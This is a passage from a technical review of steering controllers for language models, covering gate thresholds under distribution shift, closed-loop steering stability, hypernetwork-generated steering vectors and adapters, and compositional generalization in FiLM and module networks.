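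If a miss is 1,000 times as harmful as a needless push, as it might be for dangerous requests, the shift makes the always-on vector the better choice. If a miss is only three times as harmful, as it might be for tone, the shift makes it better not to steer at all. These comparisons assume that every push works and that all needless pushes do equal harm. A gentler always-on vector would do less harm per push but might also fix fewer of the 100 requests.

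Kramár and colleagues made such a judgement when they chose their threshold, giving the false-alarm rate on ordinary prompts ten times the weight of the miss rate. In the example, this would correspond to treating a miss as about ten times as bad as a needless push.

Whether a new threshold can repair a gate depends on how the shift changed the scores. In the example, the hit rate fell and the false-alarm rate rose, so the two groups' scores must have moved closer together. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width, the distance between their means fell from 3.97 to 2.17 standard deviations. A stricter threshold could restore the 1% false-alarm rate, but the hit rate would then fall to 44%.

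When all the scores move together, resetting the threshold is enough. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) found something close to this after updates to the model underneath a probe. The false-alarm rate at the old threshold moved, but the AUROC changed little. (The AUROC is the chance, in percent, that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 50.)

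A change of data can also make a probe rank examples less accurately. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports that ordinary probes trained on MATH had an AUROC of only 63.0 on GSM8K, although both are sets of mathematics problems. Probes that used each activation's similarity to a set of reference examples as input reached 75.3.

### The shift a controller causes itself

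A controller can also encounter unfamiliar activations on a familiar prompt, because its own pushes change the activations it reads later. A push changes activations in higher layers and, if it changes the next word, at every later token.

CAST avoids this problem by checking its condition only once, on the prompt, before it steers anything. In Hermes 2 Pro, it checks the condition at layer 7 and steers from layer 15 upwards. Because it doesn't check again, it cannot start steering later if a harmless-looking prompt leads to a harmful answer.

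A controller that keeps reading while it steers forms a feedback loop. *Right Token, Right Time* (Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues, 2026) analysed such a loop in its method, CLABS (closed-loop adaptive Bernoulli steering). CLABS adds the same vector at the same strength each time and decides only which tokens to steer, within a budget such as half of all tokens.

At each token, CLABS measures the alignment a, which is the activation's position along the desired direction in standard deviations from a typical value. It compares this with a target a* and updates a running average of the error:

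e = a* − a

m = (1 − r) · (previous m) + r · e

P = P₀ + k₁e + k₂m, limited to between 0 and 1

P is the probability of steering the token. The base rate P₀ keeps the method within its budget. The term k₁e responds to the current error and k₂m to the accumulated error, so control engineers call this a proportional-integral rule. Eshraghi and colleagues set k₁ to 1, k₂ and r to 0.2, and the target to 0.75. This value of r makes m an average over roughly the last five tokens. A lasting error of 0.5 eventually adds 0.6 to the probability, while an error that alternates between 0.5 and −0.5 alternately adds and subtracts about 0.51.

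### When the feedback is stable

To find out whether this loop settles down, Eshraghi and colleagues assume that steering has a simple linear effect on the next token's alignment:

next a = φa + (1 − φ)a₀ + s·z + noise

Here φ is the share of alignment that carries over from one token to the next, a₀ is the level to which alignment returns without steering, and s is the effect of steering one token. The variable z is 1 if CLABS steers the token and 0 if it does not. The loop is stable if both of these conditions hold:

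0 ≤ φ − sk₁ < 1

0 ≤ sk₂ < (2 − r)(1 + φ − sk₁) / r

Without the running average, each new token multiplies the error's average distance from its final value by φ − sk₁, and the first condition comes from this factor. The table uses invented responses, with φ = 0.8 and k₁ = 1.

| Effect of steering, s | φ − sk₁ | Distance from the final value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.5 | halves with each token |
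| 1 | −0.2 | changes sign but shrinks |
| 2 | −1.2 | changes sign and grows |

The middle case violates the condition but still settles, because the condition is sufficient for stability but not necessary. The last case is unstable in the linear model, and the controller would keep overcorrecting. The controller is the same in every row and only the language model's response to steering changes, so gains that are safe on familiar text may be unsafe on text where the same steering has a larger effect.

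Stability does not guarantee that the alignment reaches its target. With s at 0.3, k₂ at 0, a₀ at 0 and P₀ at 0.1, the error settles at 0.24. Setting k₂ to 0.2 lowers this only to 0.21. An ordinary integral controller would keep accumulating the error until the error reached zero, but CLABS gives old errors less and less weight, so it stops short of the target.

The theorem applies to the linear approximation, and Eshraghi and colleagues do not present it as a guarantee for the full model. It treats φ and s as constants, but in a real model a push can have no effect at one token and change the next word at another. That change can alter the whole answer, which is hard to describe as small random noise. CLABS also restores each steered activation to its original length and restricts its position along the steering direction. Both corrections make the effect of a push depend on the activation.

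The theorem also assumes that P stays strictly between 0 and 1. With k₁ at 1, a change of one standard deviation in alignment can move P across this range. If alignment follows a bell curve and varies as much in use as it did in calibration, the proportional term alone would keep P inside the range for at most 38% of tokens.

The experiments are therefore better evidence that CLABS works than the theorem is. Eshraghi and colleagues tested it on two models, both to reduce toxicity and to produce fearful or sad text. In one comparison on Gemma 2 2B, every method steered about half of the tokens. Steering at random lowered the toxicity score by 0.12, the proportional term alone by 0.21 and the full rule by 0.24.

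They also set the base rate P₀ while steering was active, because a value chosen on unsteered text would have made the controller steer too rarely. On new prompts, the share of tokens steered stayed within 4 percentage points of the budget. These prompts came from the same sources as the calibration prompts, so the result shows that calibration can handle the shift the controller itself causes, but not whether it can handle new kinds of text.

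### Capping the push

A cap on the steering coefficient limits the harm of a false alarm, but it does not prevent misses and it weakens steering on inputs that require a large coefficient. One way to set the cap is to record the coefficients on familiar inputs and use a value that only 1% of them exceed.

A cap on the coefficient limits how far steering moves an activation, but not where the activation ends up. With a vector of length 1, a coefficient of 4 moves an activation from 0 to 4 along the steering direction, or from 38 to 42. CLABS instead limits the final position to between 0 and 40. It also restores the activation's original length, so that steering changes only its direction.

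*In-Distribution Steering* (Vogels, Wong and colleagues, 2025) sets the limit from data. The method collects activations from prompts on which the model already shows the desired behaviour, compresses them to the directions of greatest variation, and draws a boundary that contains 95% of them. The boundary uses the Mahalanobis distance, which counts a step as longer in directions where the activations vary little. For each token, the method then uses the largest coefficient that keeps the activation inside the boundary.

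Suppose the region runs from 3 to 7 along a steering direction of length 1. An activation at 0 gets a push of 7, one at 12 gets a push of −5, and one at −10 gets a push of 17, so all three end at 7, the region's upper edge. The method therefore limits how far from familiar activations the result can be, but it does not push unfamiliar inputs more gently. If no coefficient can bring an activation into the region, the method uses the one that brings it closest.

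Vogels and colleagues tested the method on open-ended text from six models, and the table shows averages over those models. A positive score is the share of undesired answers that steering corrected, and a negative score would be the share of good answers that it spoiled. Perplexity measures how unlikely a text is according to a language model, so lower values usually mean more natural text.

| Method | Score | Perplexity |
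|---|---|---|
| Fixed coefficient of 1 | 0.32 | 4.3 |
| Fixed coefficient of 1.5 | 0.27 | 4.6 |
| In-Distribution Steering | 0.55 | 4.7 |
| MERA | 0.18 | 7.7 |

In-Distribution Steering corrected many more answers than either fixed coefficient, but its text was slightly less natural. Vogels and colleagues tried only two fixed coefficients, so a better-tuned one might reduce the difference. They also built a separate region for each behaviour from the kind of prompt they tested, so it is unclear how well a region would work on unfamiliar prompts. Even familiar prompts involve some mismatch, because the method builds the region from the last token of each prompt but applies it to the tokens of the answer.

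### Withholding the push

MERA, the last method in the table, does not always steer. With a steering direction v of length 1, its coefficient is max(0, λ − v·h), so it acts only when the activation's position along v, v·h, is below a threshold λ, and then pushes just far enough to reach it. Vogels and colleagues set λ on a spam-detection task and used the same value for all other tasks. MERA did nearly as well as In-Distribution Steering on tasks with one-token answers, but on open-ended answers to harmful requests, some of its text collapsed into repeated fragments. Perplexity on those answers reached 27.5 in Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 5.4 for In-Distribution Steering. MERA's ability to leave activations unchanged gave little protection because the threshold came from a different task.

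A stricter gate prevents false alarms but causes more misses. When Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues used CAST to reduce toxicity, its gate often stayed closed, especially in Gemma 2 2B. That model's other abilities were unharmed, but its toxicity fell only a little. Raising the steering strength could not help, because a closed gate multiplies any strength by zero.

Whether it is safe to withhold the push depends on the controller's purpose. If the controller makes answers more formal, an unsteered answer is just less formal. If it makes the model refuse dangerous requests, the model may comply with one when the push is withheld, and a moderate fixed push could be a safer fallback.

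Uncertain cases can also go to a slower but better classifier. Kramár and colleagues used their probe's classification when its score was very high or very low and sent the rest to a language model. Sending 8% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error rate than either classifier alone, though the margins of error were wide. In the earlier example, this would mean 800 extra checks for every 10,000 requests. The method also misses errors when the probe's score is extreme but wrong, which can happen with unfamiliar inputs.

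An engineer can monitor false alarms without labelling any harmful requests. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* recommends re-estimating the false-alarm rate on a trusted set of harmless prompts after each update, and this check caught most of the damaging updates. With 1,000 prompts, a rise from 1% to 5% would be obvious, because the expected number of alarms would increase from 10 to 50. Harmless prompts can't be used to measure misses, so detecting a fall in the hit rate from 95% to 70% requires examples from the new setting that are known to need steering. If one in every 100 requests needs it, finding 100 examples means labelling about 10,000 requests.

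## Testing instructions the controller was never trained on

An engineer who steers a model with fixed vectors has to collect examples of each new behaviour and compute another vector from them. A hypernetwork can skip this step because it learns from many training instructions to turn an instruction's wording into a useful vector. It can then compute a vector for an instruction it was never trained on, but that vector will work only if the learned rule also holds outside the training set.

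The idea is several years older than HyperSteer. In *Learning to Generate Task-Specific Adapters from Task Description*, Ye and Ren (2021) trained a hypernetwork to write small adapters for BART, an early text-to-text model, from task descriptions. On ZEST, a test of unseen tasks, this improved on ordinary fine-tuning by a relative 11.3%. *From Instance Training to Instruction Learning* (2024) describes a preparatory stage that splits ordinary web text into three pieces. The hypernetwork receives the first piece, the language model receives the second, and the two are trained together to predict the third. This trains the hypernetwork to turn text into useful weights before it receives any task descriptions.

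### From an instruction to a steering vector

HyperSteer takes two texts. The steering instruction s names the behaviour, for example "Output using C/C++ programming syntax", and the prompt x is the user's request, such as a question about how to sort lists of numbers. The hypernetwork G computes a vector from them:

h' = h + G(s, x)

Sun and colleagues add this vector at layer 20 for every token. The steered model, a version of Google's Gemma 2, receives x but not s, so the instruction can affect the answer only through the vector.

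The hypernetwork starts as a copy of the steered model, so it can interpret English before training begins. It reads the instruction, and a small network converts its final activation into the steering vector. Sun and colleagues compared three variants:

- The instruction-only variant reads s alone, so it produces the same vector for every prompt.
- The in-context variant reads s and x as one text.
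- The cross-attention variant reads s and also takes in the activations that the steered model computes for x at layer 20. Each layer of the hypernetwork chooses which of these activations to give the most weight. The hypernetwork in this variant omits some of the copied model's last layers.

For each pair of instruction and prompt, a model from OpenAI, gpt-4o-mini, wrote an answer y that follows the instruction. Training makes this answer more probable under steering:

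loss = −Σ log P(yₜ | x, earlier tokens of y, steering by G(s, x))

Training updates only the hypernetwork and leaves the Gemma model frozen. The full training set pairs each of about 16,000 instructions with 72 prompts, which gives the hypernetwork about 16,000 examples of how to turn an instruction into a vector.

### Scores on 500 new instructions

Sun and colleagues tested 500 instructions from the training set and 500 held-out ones, with ten prompts per instruction. All the prompts came from a collection not used in training, so the two sets differ mainly in whether the instruction is new. An AI judge graded the answers for concept, relevance and fluency. The score is the harmonic mean of these three grades, with a maximum of 2, and Yang and colleagues use the same measure. "Kept" is the score on new instructions divided by the score on trained ones.

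| Method | 2B model, trained | 2B model, new | Kept | 9B model, trained | 9B model, new | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 0.512 | 0.373 | 73% | 0.751 | 0.633 | 84% |
| In-context | 0.547 | 0.480 | 88% | 0.842 | 0.760 | 90% |
| Cross-attention | 0.742 | 0.608 | 82% | 1.091 | 0.934 | 86% |
| Prompting | 0.731 | 0.762 | 104% | 1.075 | 1.091 | 101% |

Prompting scored slightly higher on the new instructions than on the trained ones, so the new ones were probably no harder. The cross-attention variant's score fell by 0.134 on the smaller model and 0.157 on the larger, and chance is also unlikely to explain these drops. Even if the ten answers to each instruction always succeeded or failed together, the 95% margin of error for the difference between two scores would be at most about 0.12.

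Sun and colleagues give no scores for the unsteered model, so the kept share is not the same as retention, which compares gains over that model. If the unsteered 2B model had scored 0.1 on both sets, retention would be 79% for cross-attention and 66% for instruction only.

A vector generated from a new instruction can still score higher than one trained specifically for the instruction it is tested on. ReFT-r1, which trains a separate vector for every instruction, scored 0.509 on the smaller model and 0.630 on the larger, both lower than cross-attention's scores on new instructions. Mean-difference vectors scored only 0.178 and 0.322. Sun and colleagues could test these two methods only on the trained instructions, because both need examples of each behaviour.

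All the scores on the smaller model are low in absolute terms. An answer's lowest harmonic mean above zero is 1, from three grades of 1. An average of 0.608 therefore means that at least 39% of answers scored zero, by failing completely on the concept, relevance or fluency. That minimum is 63% for the instruction-only variant and 24% for prompting.

### What seeing the prompt adds

On the smaller model, cross-attention scored 0.230 higher than the instruction-only variant on trained instructions and 0.235 higher on new ones. On the larger model, the differences were 0.340 and 0.301. Seeing the prompt helps about as much with new instructions as with trained ones, but it does not reduce the drop in score from trained to new instructions. Cross-attention keeps a larger share of its score on new instructions mainly because it starts from a higher score.

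The in-context variant, whose hypernetwork reads the prompt's text, helps separate the benefit of reading the prompt from the benefit of reading the steered model's activations. On the smaller model, reading the text added 0.035 on trained instructions and 0.107 on new ones. Replacing the text with activations, as the cross-attention variant does, added a further 0.195 on trained instructions but only 0.128 on new ones. The larger model shows the same pattern. Some of what the cross-attention variant learns about using activations may therefore be specific to the instructions it was trained on.

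Part of the advantage may also come from better steering strengths. The instruction-only variant produces vectors of length 1, and a separate calculation sets their strength, while the other two variants set the length directly.

### More instructions and a deeper hypernetwork

Sun and colleagues trained HyperSteer on sets of 10 to 16,000 instructions and found that its score on new ones rose roughly with the logarithm of the number:

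score ≈ a + b·log₂(number of training instructions)

Each doubling therefore adds about the same amount, b. Going from 10 to 16,000 instructions takes 10.6 doublings, and the score cannot start below zero, so if it rises in a straight line to 0.608, b is at most 0.057. Catching up with prompting on the smaller model requires another 0.154. If the trend continued, that would take at least 2.7 more doublings, for a total of more than 100,000 instructions.

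A deeper hypernetwork also helped, mostly on new instructions. In a test on the 2B model, going from 2 to 20 layers raised the score from 0.707 to 0.733 on trained instructions and from 0.549 to 0.623 on new ones. Someone who tested only trained instructions might conclude that the shallow version was nearly as good. The test used only ten instructions, so the exact differences are uncertain.

### New labels from a familiar pool

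The held-out instructions closely resemble the training ones. Both come from labels for the features of a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many separate features. Typical labels are "references to Java interfaces and their implementations" and "proper nouns and names". Training used 16,000 such labels, so many held-out ones probably have a near match among them.

A simple linear hypernetwork shows why this matters. Suppose it represents each instruction as a list of three numbers, e, and computes the steering vector as We, where W is a matrix that starts at zero. Training covers two instructions:

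| Instruction | e | Vector |
|---|---|---|
| "References to bread" (trained) | (1, 0, 0) | v₁ |
| "References to wine" (trained) | (0, 1, 0) | v₂ |
| "References to dinner" (new) | (0.7, 0.7, 0) | 0.7v₁ + 0.7v₂ |
| "Answer only in questions" (new) | (0, 0, 1) | 0 |

The vector for dinner is a reasonable guess, because the instruction lies between two trained ones. The last instruction gets no push, because no training example changed the third column of W. HyperSteer's hypernetwork is nonlinear and would produce some vector for such an instruction, but its training would not have tested whether that vector worked.

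The pool is also favourable because every held-out label describes something for which the autoencoder had already found a direction, at or near the layer being steered. Jafari, Xue and Salim explain in *MetaSteer* (2026) that the features behind these labels come from layer 20 of the two Gemma models, which is also the layer that HyperSteer steers. An instruction such as "disagree politely, but only when the user is wrong" may have no corresponding direction.

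Two further tests would distinguish interpolation from broader generalization. The first would steer with the vector for the most similar training instruction. If that worked as well as the generated vector, HyperSteer would be doing little more than retrieving the closest training example. The second would remove a whole subject from training, such as every label about programming, and then test on it. The published scores show that HyperSteer can interpolate between similar labels in a dense set, which is useful if an engineer's instructions are of the same kind.

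### When the prompt also names the concept

MetaSteer appears to provide evidence of broader transfer. Jafari and colleagues trained one LoRA adapter per model on the parts of each layer that control attention. They trained each adapter to make answers that express a concept more probable relative to answers that don't. They then tested the adapters on the 15% of concepts they had held out and on outside benchmarks, without retraining for any of them.

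The table shows two of these benchmarks. AxBench uses the same kind of feature labels as HyperSteer, and its reference method is prompting. CLaS-Bench tests whether a model answers in a requested language, and its reference method is the best one reported for it.

| Model | AxBench, prompting | AxBench, MetaSteer | CLaS-Bench, reference | CLaS-Bench, MetaSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.97 | 1.62 | 67.8 | 75.4 |
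| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.32 | 1.55 | 84.5 | 87.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.05 | 1.51 | 81.1 | 85.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.24 | 1.52 | 94.0 | 94.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.35 | 1.57 | 62.6 | 72.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.53 | 1.59 | 80.4 | 81.6 |

However, in both training and testing, the prompt contains the user's request followed by a heading, "Steering Direction", and the concept in words. The adapter's weights are the same for every concept, so only this text specifies which concept the model should express. MetaSteer therefore strengthens the model's response to an instruction in the prompt, whereas HyperSteer conveys the instruction through a vector alone.

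These results may satisfy an engineer who can put the instruction in the prompt, but they are weak evidence that a controller can turn an unfamiliar instruction into the right internal change. To measure how much the adapter contributes, Jafari and colleagues would need to compare it with the unmodified model on exactly the same prompt. Their prompting reference instead uses AxBench's own prompts, which another language model has expanded.

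The outside benchmarks are also easier than they may look. In CLaS-Bench, the concept is an ordinary instruction such as "Respond in French", which chat models can already follow. On a personality benchmark, MetaSteer and the reference both scored at least 4.92 out of 5 on every model, so the benchmark could show almost no difference between them.

Jafari and colleagues also steered models towards emotions in games about dividing money and checked whether the models' behaviour changed in the same direction as people's. MetaSteer scored 15 to 22 points out of 30 and beat the reference in five of six models. Random changes would average 15 points, since they would be as likely to match people's as to contradict them.

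MetaSteer's AxBench scores are not comparable with HyperSteer's, although both use a harmonic mean. HyperSteer combines the three grades for each answer and then averages the results, while in MetaSteer, Jafari and colleagues average each grade over all answers before combining the three averages. If two answers receive the grades 2, 2, 0 and 0, 2, 2, the first method scores both answers 0. The second method averages the grades to 1, 2 and 1, which have a harmonic mean of 1.2.

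### Steering towards an unseen author

A condition can also consist of examples. *Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer* (Popp, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained networks to imitate a scientist's writing style from three of their abstracts. A frozen encoder turns the abstracts into a summary of the author, and a small network converts the summary into either steering vectors or a LoRA adapter. The language model receives only an outline of the new paper, so the style has to come from the predicted vectors or weights.

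The controller was trained on 203 authors and tested on new papers by those authors and by 328 others. Style accuracy is the percentage of generated abstracts that a classifier attributes to the intended author. Quality is the percentage that an AI judge prefers to the author's real abstract.

| Method | Style, seen authors | Style, unseen authors | Quality, seen authors | Quality, unseen authors |
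|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outline only | 31.0 | 22.9 | 97.9 | 97.4 |
| Three examples in the prompt | 28.1 | 18.3 | 91.5 | 90.2 |
| Extracted vector | 34.5 | 26.2 | 94.3 | 95.1 |
| Predicted vector | 35.0 | 28.4 | 89.6 | 87.5 |
| Predicted adapter | 36.5 | 31.4 | 91.3 | 95.5 |
| Fine-tuned model with examples | 49.8 | 37.5 | 38.1 | 39.0 |
| Real abstracts | 53.2 | 41.5 | | |

The first row is high because the classifier also recognises authors by their topics. Compared with that row, the predicted adapter gained 5.5 points on seen authors and 8.5 on unseen ones. This is a retention of 155%, but the figure is unreliable because the gain on seen authors is so small. The classifier correctly attributed about 103 of the 328 abstracts by unseen authors with the adapter and 75 without it. The margin of error for this gap is about 7 points, so the adapter's gain is probably real, but the predicted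 vector's gain of 5.5 points could be chance.

A real gain would still not prove that the network captured each author's style. Language models write abstracts differently from people, so making every abstract more human-like, regardless of author, might also make it easier to attribute. Popp and colleagues acknowledge that they did not rule this out. A direct test would be to give the network three abstracts by the wrong author. If accuracy stayed the same, the network's output would not depend on the author in any useful way.

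Predicted and extracted vectors were nearly perpendicular, with cosine similarities between −0.03 and −0.05, yet their style accuracy on seen authors differed by a single abstract. Comparing a predicted vector with the one extracted from examples therefore would not settle whether the controller generalizes to new instructions, because a difference in direction alone is not a reason to reject the predicted vector.

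*Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork* reports similar success with adapters generated from user profiles, including strong generalization to users unlike those in training.

### Adapters written from documents and directions

Other hypernetworks generate whole adapters from text. According to *LatentSkill* (2026), Text-to-LoRA starts from a task description and Doc-to-LoRA from a document. *SHINE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also starts from a document and generates a LoRA adapter for every layer of Qwen3-8B. The adapters total about 22 million numbers per document, compared with a few thousand for a steering vector.

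SHINE learned first to reproduce and complete passages from 6 billion tokens of text, and then to answer questions about a document given only to the hypernetwork. It generalizes well to new documents of the kinds it was trained on. The table gives F1 scores, which measure word overlap with the correct answer. They cover SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages, and versions of it that Liu and colleagues lengthened with irrelevant passages.

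| Average length | No document | SHINE adapter | Document in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 22.0 | 63.6 | 86.8 |
| 512 tokens | 22.0 | 53.4 | 85.9 |
| 1,000 tokens | 22.0 | 44.5 | 85.1 |
| 2,000 tokens | 22.0 | 37.5 | 84.9 |

SHINE's gain over having no document falls from 41.6 points in the first row to 15.5 in the last, so it keeps 37% of its gain. Putting the document in the prompt keeps 97%. The longest documents exceed the 1,150-token limit in Liu and colleagues' standard setup, but much of the loss occurs below that limit.

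Changing the purpose of the text can cause a much more severe failure. *vSFT* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) took a Doc-to-LoRA hypernetwork that had learned to store documents for question answering and used it to guide an agent through simulated household tasks, such as putting a clean tomato in the microwave. The hypernetwork received directions, examples and advice instead of documents. Without further training, the agent's success rate was close to zero. The same language model with its directions in the prompt completed 63.6% of tasks in familiar settings and 50.7% in unfamiliar ones.

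Wen and colleagues then retrained the hypernetwork on successful attempts at the household tasks. On its first attempt, the agent completed 61.4% of tasks in familiar settings and 67.9% in unfamiliar ones. With up to ten attempts, and a new adapter incorporating advice after each failure, it completed 92.9% and 92.5%, respectively. The unfamiliar settings involved the same six types of task.

The retrained hypernetwork also transferred to a very different task, writing structured data that follows a set of rules called a JSON schema. It produced more valid outputs than the original hypernetwork or prompting with the schema, especially for the hardest schemas. Training a hypernetwork to turn instructions into behaviour may therefore matter more for transfer than training it on the subject. *Parametric Skills* (2026) takes a related approach for software engineering. Its hypernetwork starts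 from SHINE's general training, then learns from attempts to solve tasks using written skills.

### When the base model disagrees

A generated adapter can carry the right information and still have no effect on the answer. *The Override Gap* (Cheng, Shi and Li, 2026) studied documents that contradict what a model learned in its original training. Accuracy with Doc-to-LoRA fell to 46.4% for the facts the model knew best.

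They attribute this to the strength of the adapter. Let m be the adapter's push towards the new answer and p the base model's preference for the old one, both measured as differences in logits. The new answer wins if

m > p

Cheng and colleagues found that m was roughly constant across documents, while p was larger for facts that had appeared more often in the original training data. If m is 5, the adapter can overturn a preference of p = 3 but not one of p = 8, even though the adapter's direction is right in both cases.

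Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Interaction in Hypernetwork-based Continual Learning*, added a third source of information. They selected 3,268 questions that Qwen3-8B answered correctly, put one false answer in the prompt and used SHINE to put a different false answer in an adapter. The model gave the prompt's answer in 57.1% of cases, the adapter's in 27.2%, its original answer in 8.8% and some other answer in the remaining 7.0%. Its confidence beforehand was highest on the questions where it kept its original answer.

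Zheng and colleagues swapped the two false answers in case one was more plausible than the other. Among the cases where the model had followed the prompt, it still did so 71% of the time after the swap. The model's choice therefore depended more on where an answer appeared than on its content. Models also failed to combine facts reliably when a question required one fact from the adapter and others from the prompt or the base model.

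These experiments concern facts, and changing tone or format with a generated adapter may be easier. But an engineer should still test new instructions that conflict with the model's default behavior or the user's prompt, because an average over instructions without such conflicts could hide this failure.

Zheng and colleagues computed a fixed steering vector from 1,000 examples. For each example, they measured how the adapter changed the activation of the last prompt token and removed the part of that change parallel to the original activation, then averaged the rest across examples. Adding the vector on 100 new examples made the adapter's answer more probable and the prompt's answer less probable.

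## Testing new combinations of familiar conditions

Testing a controller on a held-out combination of familiar conditions shows whether it learned what each condition contributes or only how to respond to whole instructions from its training set. For example, a controller trained on casual French and formal German can be tested on casual German. Researchers first studied this with FiLM layers, using questions about pictures of simple objects.

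### FiLM and the cyan cube

Perez and colleagues trained their FiLM model on CLEVR, a synthetic dataset of 700,000 questions about images of cubes, cylinders and spheres. A typical question asks how many green objects have the same size as the green metal block. The question network processes the question one word at a time and computes the scales and shifts. A pretrained vision network processes the image before the FiLM layers, and a classifier then picks one of 28 answers. The model correctly answered 97.7% of new questions of familiar types, compared with 92.6% for people.

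In a second version of the dataset, cubes in the training images were grey, blue, brown or yellow, and cylinders were red, green, purple or cyan. In the test images, the two shapes swapped colours. Spheres had every colour in both sets, so the model saw all the colours and shapes in training. Its accuracy was 98.3% on the familiar pairings and 75.6% on the swapped ones. Perez and colleagues concluded that it had partly memorized the pairings, since assuming that cubes are never cyan helps reduce training error. Further training on 30,000 examples with the swapped pairings raised accuracy on them to 96.9% but lowered accuracy on the original pairings to 80.8%.

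The researchers then tried to repair the model without any retraining. Let P be the set of scales and shifts that the question network produces for a question such as "How many cyan cubes are there?" They replaced it with a combination from three familiar questions:

P(cyan cube) = P(cyan sphere) + P(brown cube) − P(brown sphere)

The two sides are equal if P is the sum of a colour contribution and a shape contribution. The right-hand side omits anything the network has learned that is specific to the pair "cyan cube".

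The method applied to a third of the swapped-pairing questions and raised accuracy on them from 71.5% to 80.7%. Because the image network stayed the same, the question network must have caused some of the errors. Many errors remained, and the image network probably contributed to them, since it had also trained only on the familiar pairings. The method needed a parser to choose the three questions, so somebody had to know in advance what the parts were.

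### Familiar phrases in new places

*CLOSURE* (Bahdanau, de Vries and colleagues, 2019) kept CLEVR's images and recombined the phrases in its questions. CLEVR questions can identify an object by position ("left of the cube") or by a match ("the same size as the cube"), but some sentence structures contain only phrases about position. The researchers built seven tests by putting matching phrases into those structures, with 3,600 questions in each test set. For every test, they also measured accuracy on the most similar CLEVR questions.

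They compared FiLM with neural module networks. In these networks, a program generator translates the question into a program of steps, such as "find the brown cube, find the other objects of that size, report the colour", and a trained module carries out each step. Tensor modules pass a whole grid of image features to the next step, while vector modules pass a single vector. The table shows accuracy in percent on five of the tests.

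| Position of the matching phrase | FiLM, similar familiar questions | FiLM | Tensor modules, correct program | Vector modules, correct program | Vector modules, predicted program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Around a position phrase | 98.5 | 93.4 | 98.1 | 98.5 | 97.2 |
| Inside a position phrase | 98.5 | 62.0 | 79.3 | 98.7 | 97.3 |
| In a comparison | 98.9 | 66.2 | 90.7 | 98.5 | 95.3 |
| After "or" | 91.0 | 34.4 | 44.8 | 91.5 | 64.9 |
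| After "and" | 96.1 | 41.4 | 64.9 | 86.3 | 32.5 |

Over all seven tests, FiLM averaged 57%, compared with 94% on the similar familiar questions. Some of its scores are worse than they look because guessing would often be right. The "or" questions ask for a count, and the answers 1, 2 and 3 are equally common, so guessing among them would score 33%. The comparison questions have yes-or-no answers, so guessing would score 50%.

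The FiLM formula itself does not prevent recombination. The vector modules also use it, and with correct programs they averaged 94% on new combinations, close to their 97% on familiar questions. Each module computes its scales and shifts from the name of the current step and the outputs of earlier steps, whereas the original model computes them from the entire question.

However, supplying the correct program makes the task much easier. Without it, the program generator must also handle unfamiliar sentences, and on the "and" test its mistakes lowered the vector modules' accuracy from 86.3% to 32.5%. Using modules is not enough either, since tensor modules did poorly on several tests even with correct programs. In further experiments, Bahdanau and colleagues traced much of the difference between vector and tensor modules to the pooling step that reduces a module's output to a vector. A smaller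 output may limit how much modules adapt to the specific modules they were connected to in training.

Results also varied greatly between training runs. MAC, a model that attends to the question and image in several steps, averaged 63.7% on the "and" test over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 25 points. The standard deviation was 0.35 points on comparable familiar questions. A single run would therefore be weak evidence of how well this design recombines phrases, and accuracy on familiar questions would hardly help an engineer choose the best run.

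Training on a few examples of the new combinations recovered much of the lost accuracy. The researchers added 36 examples from each test to the training data and repeated them 300 times so that the original data did not outweigh them. MAC's accuracy rose from 75.2% to 91.3% on the "or" test. On comparisons it rose from 65.3% to 80.7%, still below the 99.2% it scored on similar familiar questions.

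### How a network learns whole conditions

A flexible condition encoder can learn a separate response to each whole condition instead of to each of its parts. *On the Modularity of Hypernetworks* (2020) argues that hypernetworks can effectively learn a distinct function for each condition, which lets the main network be much smaller than one that takes the condition as an extra input. This helps on familiar conditions, but if the functions for "formal German" and "casual French" are learned separately, they may contain nothing reusable for "casual German".

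A small linear controller shows how this can happen even when the parts are available. It computes a coefficient for casual tone, which should be 1 for casual answers and −1 for formal ones. Its training conditions are formal French, casual French and formal German. The encoder describes each condition with a 1 for its language and a 1 for its tone, and may add an entry that identifies the exact combination. In every row below, gradient descent starting from zero weights fits all three training conditions perfectly.

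| What the encoder supplies | Coefficient for casual German |
|---|---|
| Language and tone | 1 |
| Language, tone and a 1 for the exact combination | 0.29 |
| Language, tone and a 3 for the exact combination | 0.02 |
| The exact combination only | 0 |

The entries for exact combinations help fit the training data, so training adjusts the weights for language and tone less. Casual German has its own entry, but its weight is still zero because that combination never occurred in training.

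Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2024), in *On the Specialization of Neural Modules*, analysed this problem mathematically for linear networks with a hidden layer. The networks' inputs and outputs each contain features for an item's parts and features that identify the whole item. For example, three binary features such as size, shape and colour define eight objects. Four randomly chosen objects are enough to determine a rule based on the parts 91% of the time, but a rule that uses the identities requires all eight. They proved that, for their family of datasets, a single dense network trained by gradient descent always mixes the two kinds of feature. Only a network with completely separate paths for parts and identities learned a rule based on parts alone.

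They found a similar effect in a nonlinear network that read images of three-digit numbers. The network had to output each digit and one of 1,000 labels for the whole number. When both tasks shared the same layers, digit recognition generalized poorly to new images. When the tasks had separate layers, the test error for digit recognition was close to zero.

Perfect separation is hard to arrange, and more modules are not always better. D'Amario, Sasaki and Boix (2021), in *How Modular Should Neural Module Networks Be for Systematic Generalization?*, got the best results by giving each group of related tasks, such as those about colour, its own module. Using a separate module for every task did worse. Grouping helped most in the image encoder, the part of the network that first processes the picture. On CLEVR's swapped colours and shapes, dividing the encoder this way raised the accuracy of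 vector modules from 73.2% to 77.3%, but lowered their accuracy on familiar pairings from 98.0% to 94.4%.

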